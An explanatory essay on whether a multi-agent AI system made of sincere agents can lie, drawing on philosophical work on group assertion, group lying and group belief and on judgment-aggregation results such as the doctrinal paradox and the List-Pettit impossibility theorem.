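# Can a group of sincere AI agents tell a lie?

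## What does it take for a group to lie?

A group lies when it asserts something that the group itself believes to be false. People accuse companies and governments of lying about as readily as they accuse one another. Since about 2018, a few philosophers have tried to work out how a group can assert anything, what it would mean for a group to disbelieve its own statement, and whether a group must also intend to deceive somebody in order to lie. The same questions arise when several AI programs contribute to a single answer, because that answer can differ from what each program concluded.

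Suppose a company asks three AI agents whether a new version of its software is ready for release. Each agent finds a fault, judges the version unready, and reports its findings accurately. A fixed rule then combines the three reports into a one-line answer for the user, "The release is ready." It is not obvious whether this answer is a lie, a mistake, or something for which there is no good word.

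An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that someone has set up to carry out a task, with its own instructions and usually with tools, such as a program for running code. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents and a way of combining their outputs into one result. A sincere report is a statement that matches what the speaker believes, whether or not it is true. People disagree about whether language models believe anything, so for now the agents' verdicts will stand in for their views.

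### Falsehoods and lies

The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines lying as making a false statement with the intention to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives a counterexample. A believes that the board meets on Wednesday. A sincerely tells B that there is no board meeting on Thursday, hoping B will conclude that there is none all week. If the board does meet on Thursday, the dictionary's definition makes A a liar, even though A believed the statement. The definition that philosophers most commonly accept depends instead on what the speaker believes. To lie is to tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it.

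An honest error is therefore not a lie, however much damage it does. A lie can also turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes Gris is with his cousins. The guards go there and find Gris. On the common definition, Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true. Some philosophers add to this definition the requirement that a lie be false.

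So in the release case, whether the system lied depends on what it believes, not on whether the software works. If all three agents are wrong and the new version works perfectly, the user has received a true answer, but the system may still have lied. If the version is broken and the system somehow believes it is sound, the answer is only mistaken. A group's beliefs are much harder to establish than Ibbieta's. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, gives a real example of this difficulty. In 2019 the new head of the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, contradicting what the agency's own scientists had written in reports for years. He spoke as the agency's head, so the claim was the agency's. Even if he believed it, the agency might not have.

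### The three-part schema

The usual way to define a group lie is to take the definition for individuals and put a group in the speaker's place. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, calls the result the Group Lie Schema. A group G lies to an audience B if and only if:

1. G asserts that p;
2. G believes that p is false;
3. G intends thereby to deceive B about p.

Jennifer Lackey, the philosopher whose work much of this debate responds to, defends a version of it. In Lackey's 2021 book, as quoted by Hormio, G must state p to B, believe that p is false, and intend "to be deceptive to B with respect to whether p". Lackey chose "to be deceptive" to cover both attempts to make B believe p and attempts to conceal information from B about whether p is true, which allows for liars who have no hope that anyone will believe them.

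Marsili still requires the group to assert something, but he is stricter about what counts as asserting. He drops the requirement that the group intend to deceive, and he loosens the requirement that it believe its statement is false. Each change affects which statements by a multi-agent system could count as lies.

### How a group asserts something

Lackey (2017) argues in *Group Assertion* that groups speak in two ways. In the rarer way, all the members coordinate to convey the message together. Her example is a tour group stranded on a desert island whose members jointly spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. Researchers who compose a sentence together in a shared document also assert it jointly. If each of them writes a separate part of the article, Lackey counts the result as only a collection of individual assertions.

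Far more often, a group speaks through a spokesperson authorized to speak for it. The spokesperson need not belong to the group and can be a hired lawyer, for example. The authority can come from a vote, a contract, inheritance, or a lack of objections. A spokesperson can have it without the approval of the audience or the group's members. Suppose a police chief in a sexist town has the sole power to appoint the department's spokesperson and appoints a woman, Jane. Her statements are the department's even if the townspeople refuse to listen to her and her fellow officers reject the appointment.

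Spokespersons also improvise, so a group can assert something that none of its members has ever considered. In one of Lackey's cases, the tobacco company Philip Morris tells its spokesperson that smoking is safe, no matter what. When a journalist asks about a disease that nobody at the company has heard of, the spokesperson denies that smoking causes it, and that denial is the company's assertion. Lackey distinguishes bad spokespersons from rogue ones. A bad spokesperson uses her authority incompetently, for instance by misunderstanding what the board decided, but her statement still belongs to the group. A rogue spokesperson speaks only for herself, because she exceeds her authority or acts in some other capacity, for instance as an employee trying to expose the company. Similarly, an AI agent that garbles the other agents' findings when it writes a system's final answer resembles the bad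 spokesperson, and the garbled answer is the system's own.

Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the division into two kinds. He argues that it leaves out some highly collaborative assertions by research groups and wrongly includes groups that merely act as proxies for an individual. He replaces it with a single test, whether the speaker or speakers exercise the authority to assert on the group's behalf. He and Lackey both require authority when a single output is given on behalf of the whole group, which is the case that matters most for multi-agent systems.

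Authority to speak is not enough for a lie, however, because a spokesperson can mislead without asserting anything false. Marsili imagines a company, Nicotella, whose board learns that the battery of its new e-cigarette can explode. The board hides the finding and has its advertisements claim only that the smoke is safe. The claim is true, but it leaves buyers with the impression that the device is safe, as the board intends. On Lackey's account, a group asserts whatever its spokesperson reasonably intends to convey, so Nicotella asserted that the device is safe and therefore lied. Marsili thinks Nicotella misled the public without lying. Lackey's account has the same problem with advice. A cosmetics company that advises customers to use its conditioner with its own shampoo, knowing that the pairing has no advantage, implies a falsehood without asserting one.

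Marsili therefore defines group assertion in terms of commitment. A spokesperson asserts p for a group only if they utter something whose content is p, present p as true, and commit the group to p with the authority to do so. A committed group has to give reasons if someone challenges the claim, and it is open to sanctions, such as a loss of reputation, if the claim proves false. Members who speak jointly must meet the same conditions together. The amendment is a clear improvement for defining lies, though Marsili concedes that Lackey's broader notion may suit testimony, since people do testify by implication. Under the amended definition, if a system's agents have found a serious fault that no test covers and the system answers "all tests pass", it misleads the user but does not lie.

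Can a multi-agent system assert anything? In a footnote, Lackey considers a committee whose three members each submit different information to an automated system, which combines it and publishes a conclusion as the committee's view without any member knowing. She denies that the committee has, strictly speaking, asserted the conclusion, because no one intends to convey it and because the committee could learn it by reading its own report. Yet in an interview with 3:AM Magazine, she allows that a group can testify to something none of its members would, as when a spokesperson conveys the aggregate of data that the members entered separately. The two cases differ because the automated committee has no speaker.

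A multi-agent system's final answer fills that role, because the people who run the system present it to users as the source of answers and make the final output its way of giving them. Lackey's committee exists apart from the software that aggregates its data, so it can disown what the software publishes, but a multi-agent system consists of its agents and the rule that combines them, so the answer can't be anyone else's. Anyone who thinks only a being with intentions can assert will still object, and on that view no multi-agent system lies, regardless of how its agents vote.

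### Does a liar have to want to deceive?

Marsili argues that lying does not require an intention to deceive. In his first example, a security camera has filmed Pete, a robber, at the scene. Pete knows that no one will believe a denial, but he denies being there anyway because an odd local law will lower his bail if he does, and he plans to skip bail. The group version is an invented sequel to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Everyone knows, on conclusive evidence, that the directors commissioned the device that cheated the tests, but a loophole protects them as long as the company maintains that they were unaware of it. Volkswagen therefore issues statements denying that they knew, without expecting the public or the jury to believe them. Both denials look like lies, though neither speaker is trying to deceive.

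Lackey answers that Pete still means to conceal information. Marsili replies, following the philosopher Don Fallis, that you cannot conceal something from people who already have it on film. Pete might irrationally intend to do so, but we can easily imagine him lying just as much without that intention. Lackey has since argued that Pete conceals the further evidence that his confession would provide. Marsili answers that Pete can withhold a confession but can hardly conceal one that does not exist.

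The strength of this argument depends on whether one shares the intuition about Pete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the common definition implies that a witness who gives false testimony under oath, without intending anyone to believe it, commits perjury but does not lie. A defender of that definition can treat Pete and Volkswagen the same way. Marsili's view fits ordinary usage better, since most people would call Volkswagen's statements lies without asking what the company hoped to achieve. The choice of definition matters a great deal for groups. If lying requires an intention to deceive, a group of sincere members can lie only if the group has an intention that none of them has, and it is far from clear that this is possible.

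### How sure must the group be?

Doubt raises a problem for the remaining part of the schema, that the group believes its statement false. In an example loosely based on the run-up to the US invasion of Iraq, Marsili stipulates that the members of the National Security Council receive reports of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, together with better evidence that someone fabricated the reports. They agree that Iraq probably has no such weapons, though they cannot rule them out. They also agree that this is a good opportunity to justify a war, so they suppress the contrary evidence and issue a memorandum stating flatly that Iraq has the weapons.

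Each member thinks the memorandum is probably false, but none outright believes that it is. Under the schema, then, the group has not lied, which is hard to accept. Such cases are common. Companies and governments usually have to judge risks on incomplete evidence, so a definition that excused every doubtful speaker would excuse most of them.

One repair, which draws on the philosophers Thomas Carson and Roy Sorensen, is to require only that the group does not believe what it asserts. This counts the Council's statement as a lie, but it also counts statements that don't seem to be lies. Marsili describes a version of BP's response to the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, adapted from Lackey, in which the managers announce that the chemicals they are spraying are safe without knowing or trying to find out whether this is true. Following Harry Frankfurt, philosophers call this bullshit, because the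 speaker does not care whether the statement is true, whereas a liar states the opposite of what they believe. The repair also counts some honest forecasts as lies. A group that thinks rain is likely, but is not sure enough to believe that it will rain, may announce that it will rain tomorrow. That overstates its confidence, but it would be odd to call it a lie.

Marsili's own condition, graded insincerity, is that the group is more confident that p is false than that p is true. If the group's confidence can be expressed as a probability, this means the group gives p a probability below one half. The Council meets the condition. BP's managers do not, because they lean neither way, and neither do the forecasters, because they lean towards what they announce. Marsili does not claim a sharp boundary. The more confident a group is that its statement is false, the more plainly it lies.

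A group can also lie about its intentions, which a definition based only on confidence about facts would miss. Marsili imagines a university faculty that pledges never again to accept money from a disgraced donor. Its members are almost certain that the donor, now in financial trouble, will not offer any, so they believe that the faculty will never take the money. But they have also agreed to take it if it is offered, so the pledge misrepresents what they intend. Marsili's final definition therefore covers both belief and intention, on which a group lies if it asserts p, thereby expresses one of these states towards p, and is closer to having that state towards not-p. For a verdict on a software release, the relevant state is belief, so the test is whether the group is more confident that the verdict is false than that it is true.

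The definition gives no method for calculating a group's confidence from its members' views. Marsili leaves this open and gives the example of a group in which 10% are certain that p is true, 20% think it likely, 30% are undecided, 25% think it likely false and 15% are certain that it is false. More members lean against p than towards it, by 40% to 30%, but the definition doesn't establish that counting members is the right way to measure the group's confidence.

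The three agents in the release case pose no such difficulty for a head count, since all of them judge the release unready. But counting heads is only one theory of group belief, and on some rival theories the procedure that produced "ready" also determines what the system believes. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, writes that lying requires "daylight" between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes. Sincere members say what they believe, so their group can lie only if its statement differs from its own belief. There is some reason to think this can happen. Dunn, in a review of *The Epistemology of Groups*, reports Lackey's reasoning that one can authorise someone else to speak, but not to believe, on one's behalf. A group's statements and its beliefs may therefore have different sources. If they have the same source in the release case, the user was at worst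 given a mistaken answer.

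## How can a group reach a conclusion that all its members reject?

Three agents who all judge a software release unready can produce the answer "ready" by majority voting. Suppose the release must meet three requirements, and each agent thinks it fails a different one. If the agents vote on each requirement separately, each one passes two to one, and a program that checks whether all three passed will report that the release is ready. Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts in the 1980s. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since worked out how general it is and what a group has to give up to avoid it.

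### The doctrinal paradox

Kornhauser and Sager (1986), two law professors at New York University, complained that theories of adjudication dealt almost entirely with appeals, yet ignored the fact that a group of judges decides them. The example that their work made standard is a small contract dispute. Under the law, a court must find the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. Three judges hold these views:

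| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Contract and breach are the premises here, and liability is the conclusion. Each judge's answers are consistent. Judge 2 thinks the parties had a contract and the defendant kept it. Judge 3 thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade, but the contract was never valid. The majority answers still contradict each other, because a different pair of judges accepts each premise and only Judge 1 accepts both. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, since legal doctrine fixes how the premises determine the conclusion.

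This puzzle has come up in real courts. Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, describes *Arizona v Fulminante*, in which the US Supreme Court had to revise a trial if the defendant's confession was coerced and had affected the outcome. Of the three justices whose votes Porello sets out, one accepted both premises, one only the coercion, and one only the effect on the outcome. The puzzle is older than its name. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, point to similar observations by the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson in 1837 and by Vacca, writing in an Italian journal of legal philosophy, in 1921.

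For such cases, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) proposed a "metavote" in *The One and the Many*, in which the judges discuss and then vote on which method of deciding to use. They would consider, for example, whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it, and how serious its consequences are. This would work well if the judges chose a method on its merits. But if each judge backed the method that led to their own verdict, Judges 2 and 3 would outvote Judge 1, and the metavote would amount to a vote on liability.

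### Any group that gives reasons

Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the problem can arise in any group that tries to base its judgments on reasons, not just in legal settings. He therefore called it "discursive" instead of "doctrinal". He also preferred "dilemma" to "paradox", because the group faces a hard choice between two ways of deciding, which is not strictly a paradox.

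A promotions committee, for instance, has to judge whether a candidate is qualified, experienced enough and likely to get on with colleagues before it can decide whether to promote them. The votes can also take place on different days. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose every member thinks the party can fund either measure alone, but not both without cuts elsewhere. The two earlier votes then commit the party to the cuts. But if the January and June majorities had different members, most of the party may sincerely think in September that no cuts are necessary.

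The dilemma also arises when any one of several reasons would be enough. In another of Pettit's examples, the workers at a company agree to introduce a clocking-in system if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that the others are doing their share. One worker accepts only the first reason, another only the second, and a third accepts neither. Two of the three workers favour the system, but each reason fails by two votes to one, so if they vote on the reasons, they will turn the system down.

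This is the contract case in reverse. When a group votes on each reason separately, it can approve what most members oppose if the decision requires every reason to hold, and block what most members favour if it requires only one. The phrasing of the questions therefore matters a lot. If a group looks for serious faults by voting on each suspected fault in turn, it can conclude that there are none even though most or all of its members have each found one.

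### When every member disagrees

In the contract case, one member still accepts the conclusion. For every member to reject it, the case needs another premise. List and Pettit add one to a workplace example that Pettit had given with two premises. Employees who own their company are deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety measure, perhaps a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if and only if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective, and they could bear the loss of pay.

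| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, but all three workers reject the conclusion the premises support. Nobody has misreported anything or reasoned badly.

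This result requires at least three premises. With two, the majorities must share at least one member, so if both premises pass, somebody accepts both and therefore accepts the conclusion. With three, any two of the majorities still overlap, but there may be nobody who belongs to all three. With more premises, the result can occur even when each majority is very large. If ten people vote on ten requirements and each finds a different one unmet, every requirement passes by nine votes to one, but all ten people reject the conclusion that every requirement is met.

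This also suggests requiring a larger majority for each premise as a safeguard. All the members can reject the conclusion only if each of them rejects at least one premise. If a group with three premises required more than two thirds of its members to accept each one, fewer than a third could reject each one. At least one member would then accept all three premises, and so the conclusion. In a group of three, though, this rule would require unanimity.

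### Three ways to count the votes

There are three obvious rules for a group in this position. *Proposition-wise majority* takes a separate majority vote on every premise and on the conclusion. The *premise-based procedure* takes majority votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion from the results. The *conclusion-based procedure* leaves all the reasoning to the individual members and takes a majority vote on the conclusion alone. The rules lead to different results in both cases:

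| | Contract case | Pay-sacrifice case |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition-wise majority | Contract and breach, but no liability | All three premises accepted, but no sacrifice |
| Premise-based procedure | Liable, against two judges out of three | Sacrifice, against all three workers |
| Conclusion-based procedure | Not liable, with no finding on contract or breach | No sacrifice, with no finding on the reasons |

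Pettit points out that the last two rules both match familiar practices. A meeting follows the premise-based procedure when the chair asks for a show of hands on each consideration and then announces the decision that follows from the results. It follows the conclusion-based procedure when members debate the considerations together and then vote only on the decision.

Each rule has a drawback. Under proposition-wise majority, the group contradicts itself, and anyone who has to act on its judgments can't tell which to follow. The conclusion-based procedure follows what members think about the decision but leaves the group with no agreed reasons for it, which is awkward for a court that has to justify its verdicts. The premise-based procedure provides both a decision and reasons, but it overrides what some or all of the members think should be done. Dunn describes a theory on which a group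 believes whatever this procedure yields.

Pettit favours making the group itself consistent wherever feasible, and a group that has to answer to outsiders does have reason to avoid contradictory commitments. But consistency alone doesn't favour the premise-based procedure, because, as List and Pettit note, a group could also become consistent by keeping its vote on the conclusion and giving up one of the premises. In the pay-sacrifice case, the workers might reason that since all of them oppose the sacrifice, at least one premise must be wrong. The votes don't show which one, though, because all three premises passed by the same margin. It also isn't always clear which statements should count as premises. Someone who is surer that the pay sacrifice is a bad idea than of any single reason against it may treat the decision itself as the starting point.

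The premise-based procedure also gives members a reason to vote insincerely. Worker 1 thinks the danger is serious. If Worker 1 votes that it isn't, the premise fails and the sacrifice does not go ahead, as all three workers want. The other two could each do the same with a premise they accept. The group therefore makes the decision that none of them wants only if all three vote sincerely.

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) proves that, for the premise-based procedure, working out whether a member can gain by misreporting is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is little protection in a group of three, where anyone can see which vote to change. Under rules such as proposition-wise majority, a false vote on one question has no effect on the others, so there is no incentive to misreport, at least for a member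 who only wants the group's judgments to match their own on as many questions as possible.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can avoid all of these drawbacks, given some modest-looking assumptions. Their theorem covers any group of at least two members that judges at least two separate statements, the statement that both are true, and the negations of these.

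Three of the conditions concern how the rule treats the members' views:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of views, provided that each member's own views are complete, consistent and closed under deduction.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which views. If two members swapped all their judgments, the group's judgments would stay the same.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and it depends on them in the same way for every statement.

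The other three conditions require the group's judgments to meet the standards that the theorem assumes for each member. The judgments must be complete, meaning that for every statement the group accepts either it or its negation; consistent, meaning that the group never accepts both; and deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all six conditions.

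The contract case is enough to show why. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the court's verdict on a statement depends only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that there was not both a contract and a breach. The court must therefore accept all three statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, since it has not accepted the negation. It then has to accept that there was a contract, but it has already declined to.

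The argument extends to groups of other sizes. For a larger odd number of judges, we can add judges in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, which keeps the numbers equal. For an even number, we can have as many judges accept "both" as "not both". The court must then accept both statements, which makes it inconsistent, or neither, which makes it incomplete.

The proof applies to majority voting, to rules that require two thirds of the votes or unanimity, and even to a rule under which the minority wins. The theorem matters mainly because this generality shows that the dilemma is not only a defect of simple majorities. List and Pettit compare it to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's preferences, though theirs concerns judgments about what is true.

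Each of the three voting rules fails a different requirement of the theorem. Proposition-wise majority satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity, but its results are not deductively closed, because the court accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court then accepts everything that follows from its judgments, it contradicts itself. List and Pettit consider either result too irrational to guide action.

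The premise-based procedure violates systematicity. In the pay-sacrifice case, a premise needs two votes to pass, but the conclusion passes with none. The procedure meets the other five conditions as long as the premises are logically independent and together determine the conclusion, as they do here.

The conclusion-based procedure violates completeness because the group takes no position on the premises, so Endriss and colleagues leave it out of their analysis. Strictly speaking, it also violates systematicity, because it counts only the votes on the conclusion.

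A group can also guarantee consistency by abandoning anonymity and letting one person's judgments settle everything, but that hardly amounts to a group decision. Or it can abandon completeness by requiring very large majorities. With *k* questions, including the conclusion, the group's judgments will never contradict each other if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. For the three workers and their four questions, this means unanimity, and they would agree only that they should not make the sacrifice. List and Pettit warn that a group with such a demanding rule would rarely decide anything.

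Finally, the members may happen to hold views that don't produce the dilemma. List found that it cannot arise in an odd-numbered group if the members can be lined up so that, for each statement, those who accept it all stand on one side of those who reject it. The middle member then agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's views are as consistent as that member's. The three judges cannot be lined up this way. Judge 1 would have to stand at one end, as the only judge who accepts liability, but would also have to stand next to both Judge 2 and Judge 3. Discussion might bring a group closer to such an order, but no rule can guarantee it.

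In practice, systematicity is the condition to question. List and Pettit call it demanding, and a group has little reason to treat its conclusions in the same way as its reasons. But a group that drops systematicity to reason from its premises may reach a decision that none of its members support.

### How often the dilemma arises

The chance of a dilemma in a group of three can be calculated directly. With two premises, each member can accept both, accept only the first, accept only the second, or reject both, so the group has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations of views. A dilemma arises only when one member accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. There are six ways to assign these views to three people, so if all 64 combinations are equally likely, the chance of a dilemma is 6 in 64, or about 9.4%.

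People usually do better than guessing. Suppose both premises are true, each member judges each premise correctly with probability *a*, and all judgments are independent. A member then accepts both premises with probability *a*², and accepts a particular one and rejects the other with probability *a*(1 − *a*). The chance of a dilemma is therefore 6*a*⁴(1 − *a*)². At an accuracy of 0.8, the chance is 9.8%, which is no lower than if the members guessed. It peaks at 13.2% when accuracy is two thirds.

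The same method gives figures for three premises, all of them true. They include the chance that all three members reject the conclusion while every premise passes, which is 6*a*⁶(1 − *a*)³:

| Accuracy of each judgment | Two premises: dilemma | Three premises: dilemma | Three premises: all members reject the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 9.4% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 12.4% | 15.2% | 1.8% |
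| 0.8 | 9.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 3.9% | 9.9% | 0.3% |

So a group that votes separately on three requirements may often face a dilemma, but it is uncommon for every member to reject the group's conclusion. The figures also depend on how many premises are true. At an accuracy of 0.8, the chance of a dilemma with two premises falls to 2.5% if only one premise is true and to 0.6% if neither is.

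When a dilemma occurs, which verdict is more likely to be right depends on how accurate the members are and how many premises there are. Suppose each premise is as likely to be true as false before anyone votes, independently of the others, and each member is 80% accurate. A two-to-one vote for a premise then makes it 80% likely to be true, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one vote that is 80% reliable. In the contract case, the chance that both premises are true is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the premise-based verdict is probably correct. In the pay-sacrifice case, the chance that all three premises are true is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the conclusion that every worker rejects is barely more likely to be true than false. With slightly less accurate workers, it would be more likely to be false.

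List identifies conditions under which the chance of a dilemma tends to 1 as a group grows, and others under which it tends to 0, in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2001) and its published version, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005).

This happens because in a large group, the share of members who accept a statement is close to the probability that any one member accepts it. If both premises are true and members are 60% accurate, about 60% will accept each premise but only 36% will accept both, so a dilemma is almost certain. At 80% accuracy, 64% accept both, and the dilemma disappears. For half the members to accept the conclusion, accuracy must be about 71% with two premises, 79% with three and 93% with ten. Below these levels, adding members makes a dilemma more likely.

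List also suggested that the dilemma is more likely to occur than Condorcet's paradox, the better-known puzzle in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

These calculations assume that all members are equally likely to hold any given view, which is rarely realistic. The computer scientists Liu and Xia allowed members to differ. In their model, each member's judgments follow one of a set of probability distributions, and they study the assignments of distributions that make a dilemma most likely and least likely. The members' tendencies can be related in any way, but the random variation around them must be independent, and every combination of judgments must have some chance of occurring.

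Under these assumptions, they proved that as the group grows, the chance of a dilemma can only be exactly zero, shrink exponentially, shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or stay above some fixed level. The square-root case occurs only if the conclusion depends on a single premise. In one of their examples with two premises, each member has either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both, and the chance of a dilemma shrinks exponentially whatever the adversary does. Simulations with a million trials for each assignment of distributions matched the predictions.

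By contrast, Liu and Xia showed that if members' views are completely random, the risk under majority voting is either zero or stays at a constant level, depending on how the premises determine the conclusion. For a conclusion that requires two premises, a short calculation gives a risk of about 25%. Each premise passes half the time, so both pass a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of the members accept the conclusion.

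It is much harder to establish how often real groups run into the dilemma. Liu and Xia blame a lack of data, since many of the classic examples come from courts and similar bodies, whose decisions are infrequent and often private. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, suggests another reason. Outside the courts, people seldom state their views on every connected question and then count votes. They usually keep talking until they reach some agreement, so a dilemma may exist among their initial views without anyone noticing.

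## What does a group believe when its members reject its official conclusion?

The three workers who vote on each premise in turn end up with a pay sacrifice that none of them wants. The votes alone do not settle whether the group believes it should make the sacrifice. Most philosophers who write about groups accept that groups have beliefs, but they disagree about whether these depend on what the members think, what the members agree to, how the group reasons or how it behaves. Usually all four give the same answer. The disagreement matters in divergence cases, in which a group has an attitude, or makes a statement, that its members do not share.

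### Adding up the members' beliefs

On the summative account, a group believes what all or most of its members believe. This fits much of our ordinary talk about groups. In an example from Pettigrew's *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), the remark that Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was dishonest only summarises what most Russians thought. The account also explains group belief by the ordinary beliefs of individuals, without supposing that a group has a mind over and above the minds of its members.

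Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, points out that the staff of a local Apple store belong to Apple but do not decide what Apple believes. Philosophers therefore often count only the operative members, the people whose position gives them a say in the group's decisions. On this view, what a group believes depends on its members' positions as well as their beliefs. Ball, in *Critical Notice*, imagines two companies that have the same members with the same beliefs. In one, the chief executive believes a certain claim and a junior employee rejects it. In the other, the two have swapped jobs. One company might well believe the claim while the other does not.

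It is harder to settle how many members must share a belief for the group to hold it. In *Group Belief* (2021), Faria considers a Vatican Council in which half the members believe that women can be priests and half reject this. If a few believers were enough, the Council could believe both that women can be priests and that they cannot. If most members had to agree, the account would miss groups such as political parties, where a few influential people may hold a view on the party's behalf. Faria defends only the weaker claim that a group cannot believe something that none of its members believes, which leaves open what else group belief requires.

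### Agreeing on a view

Supporters of a different account think such cases are common. Lackey, who disagrees with them, describes a typical one in *Group belief*, an article for Oxford University Press. A philosophy department is choosing the last candidate to admit to its graduate programme. After hours of discussion, the members agree that Jane Smith is the most qualified, though none of them believes it. They think only that the administration is most likely to approve her. From then on, the department tells people that Smith is the most qualified, defends this claim to administrators and recruits her heavily. Supporters of the account argue that the most natural explanation is that the department believes she is the most qualified.

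This is the main argument for the joint acceptance account, on which a group believes what its members jointly agree to accept as the group's position. In the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's version, all the members must openly express their willingness to accept the view together, and this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Tuomela (1992), in *Group beliefs*, adds that members or their representatives must accept the view while acting in their proper roles, and that their acceptance commits every member to go on accepting it. On his account, a board can settle what a company believes on behalf of employees who were not at the meeting.

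The account also explains why a group sometimes doesn't believe something that all its members believe. Gilbert imagined an anthropologist who finds that each member of a tribe believes the north is the region of force and destruction, but is afraid to tell anyone. It would be odd for the anthropologist to report this as the tribe's belief.

### Accepting without believing

Faria denies that groups like the department believe what they agree on. His own example is a church committee whose members all privately support gay marriage but agree to oppose it because they think their decision should represent the Catholic Church. He thinks the committee accepts the position without believing it, much as a lawyer can accept a client's innocence in court while believing the client is guilty.

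He gives two reasons for separating acceptance from belief. People can't decide to believe that the United States is still a British colony, but they can decide to accept something for a purpose. They can also accept something that they feel is false, whereas what they believe seems true to them. The committee's members chose their position directly, to represent the Church, so what they produced was not a belief. An official position can explain the group's behaviour as well as a belief could, since a department that has agreed to recruit Smith will do so.

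This reply is convincing about the department, but it doesn't carry over to the pay sacrifice. The department's members chose their statement for its effect on the administration, whereas the workers voted on what they thought was true, and the conclusion followed from their votes. Anyone who denies that the workers' group believes its conclusion therefore needs another reason.

Some compromises are hard to classify. In a case Faria takes from the philosopher Georgi Gardiner, 200 people each rank ten photographed birds by beauty. All of them put BlueBird second, their other rankings differ widely, and the group eventually names BlueBird the most beautiful. Faria treats this as a choice made for the sake of agreement. But if the 200 people had decided in advance to choose the bird with the best average ranking, because they thought that was the best measure of beauty, the result would be harder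 to dismiss as a matter of convenience.

### Following the reasons, or the behaviour

On the premise-based account, which Lackey and others attribute to Pettit, a group believes what its premise-based procedure yields. Pettigrew makes explicit that the members must all know that the premises settle the conclusion. The account is attractive for groups that give reasons. If the workers' group tells a safety inspector that the danger is serious, the measure would work and the cost is bearable, and that nothing else matters to the decision, the inspector can fairly expect the group to stand by the conclusion.

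We credit people with beliefs because this helps to explain and predict their behaviour. Functionalists hold that a group has a belief if some state of the group plays the same role. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) describes an agent as a system that represents how things are, has aims for how they should be, and acts on both. The system can be made of anything, so a group's belief might partly consist in its rules or records. Pettigrew gives the example of a university that pays women less and promotes them less often. It may make sense to say that the university believes women's work is worth less, even though few people there think so.

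Ball suggests a case with no conflict of opinion. An organisation has a written policy for a rare kind of situation, but its author has left and no current member has read it or has a view on the matter. If the situation arises, members will look up the policy and follow it. Even before they do, the organisation is in a state that will guide its action as a belief would, and Ball compares looking up the policy to a person recalling something. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, similarly argue that a group can know something that none of its members knows if its structure for acquiring knowledge works properly.

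### The objection from lies

Lackey's objection to the joint acceptance account, which she calls decisive, begins with a slightly fictionalised story about the tobacco company Philip Morris:

1. A group lies only if it states something that it believes to be false.
2. The directors of Philip Morris all believe, on the scientific evidence, that smoking is addictive and harmful. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position is that it is neither. The company publishes this position in its advertisements.
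3. On the joint acceptance account, the directors' agreement is enough for the company to believe that smoking is neither addictive nor harmful.
4. The advertisements therefore state what the company believes, so they are not lies.
5. But they are a paradigm of corporate lying, so the account is wrong.

Lackey concludes that any adequate account of group belief must distinguish a group that states its belief from one that lies. Dunn thinks her diagnosis is correct. Joint acceptance makes group belief too voluntary. On this account, a company can avoid lying by having its members jointly accept whatever suits it, though a person can't avoid lying by deciding to believe whatever suits them.

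She makes the same objection to the premise-based account, because groups choose their voting rules. As Dunn reports her argument, a group that dislikes its belief could keep changing its rule until it got the belief it wanted.

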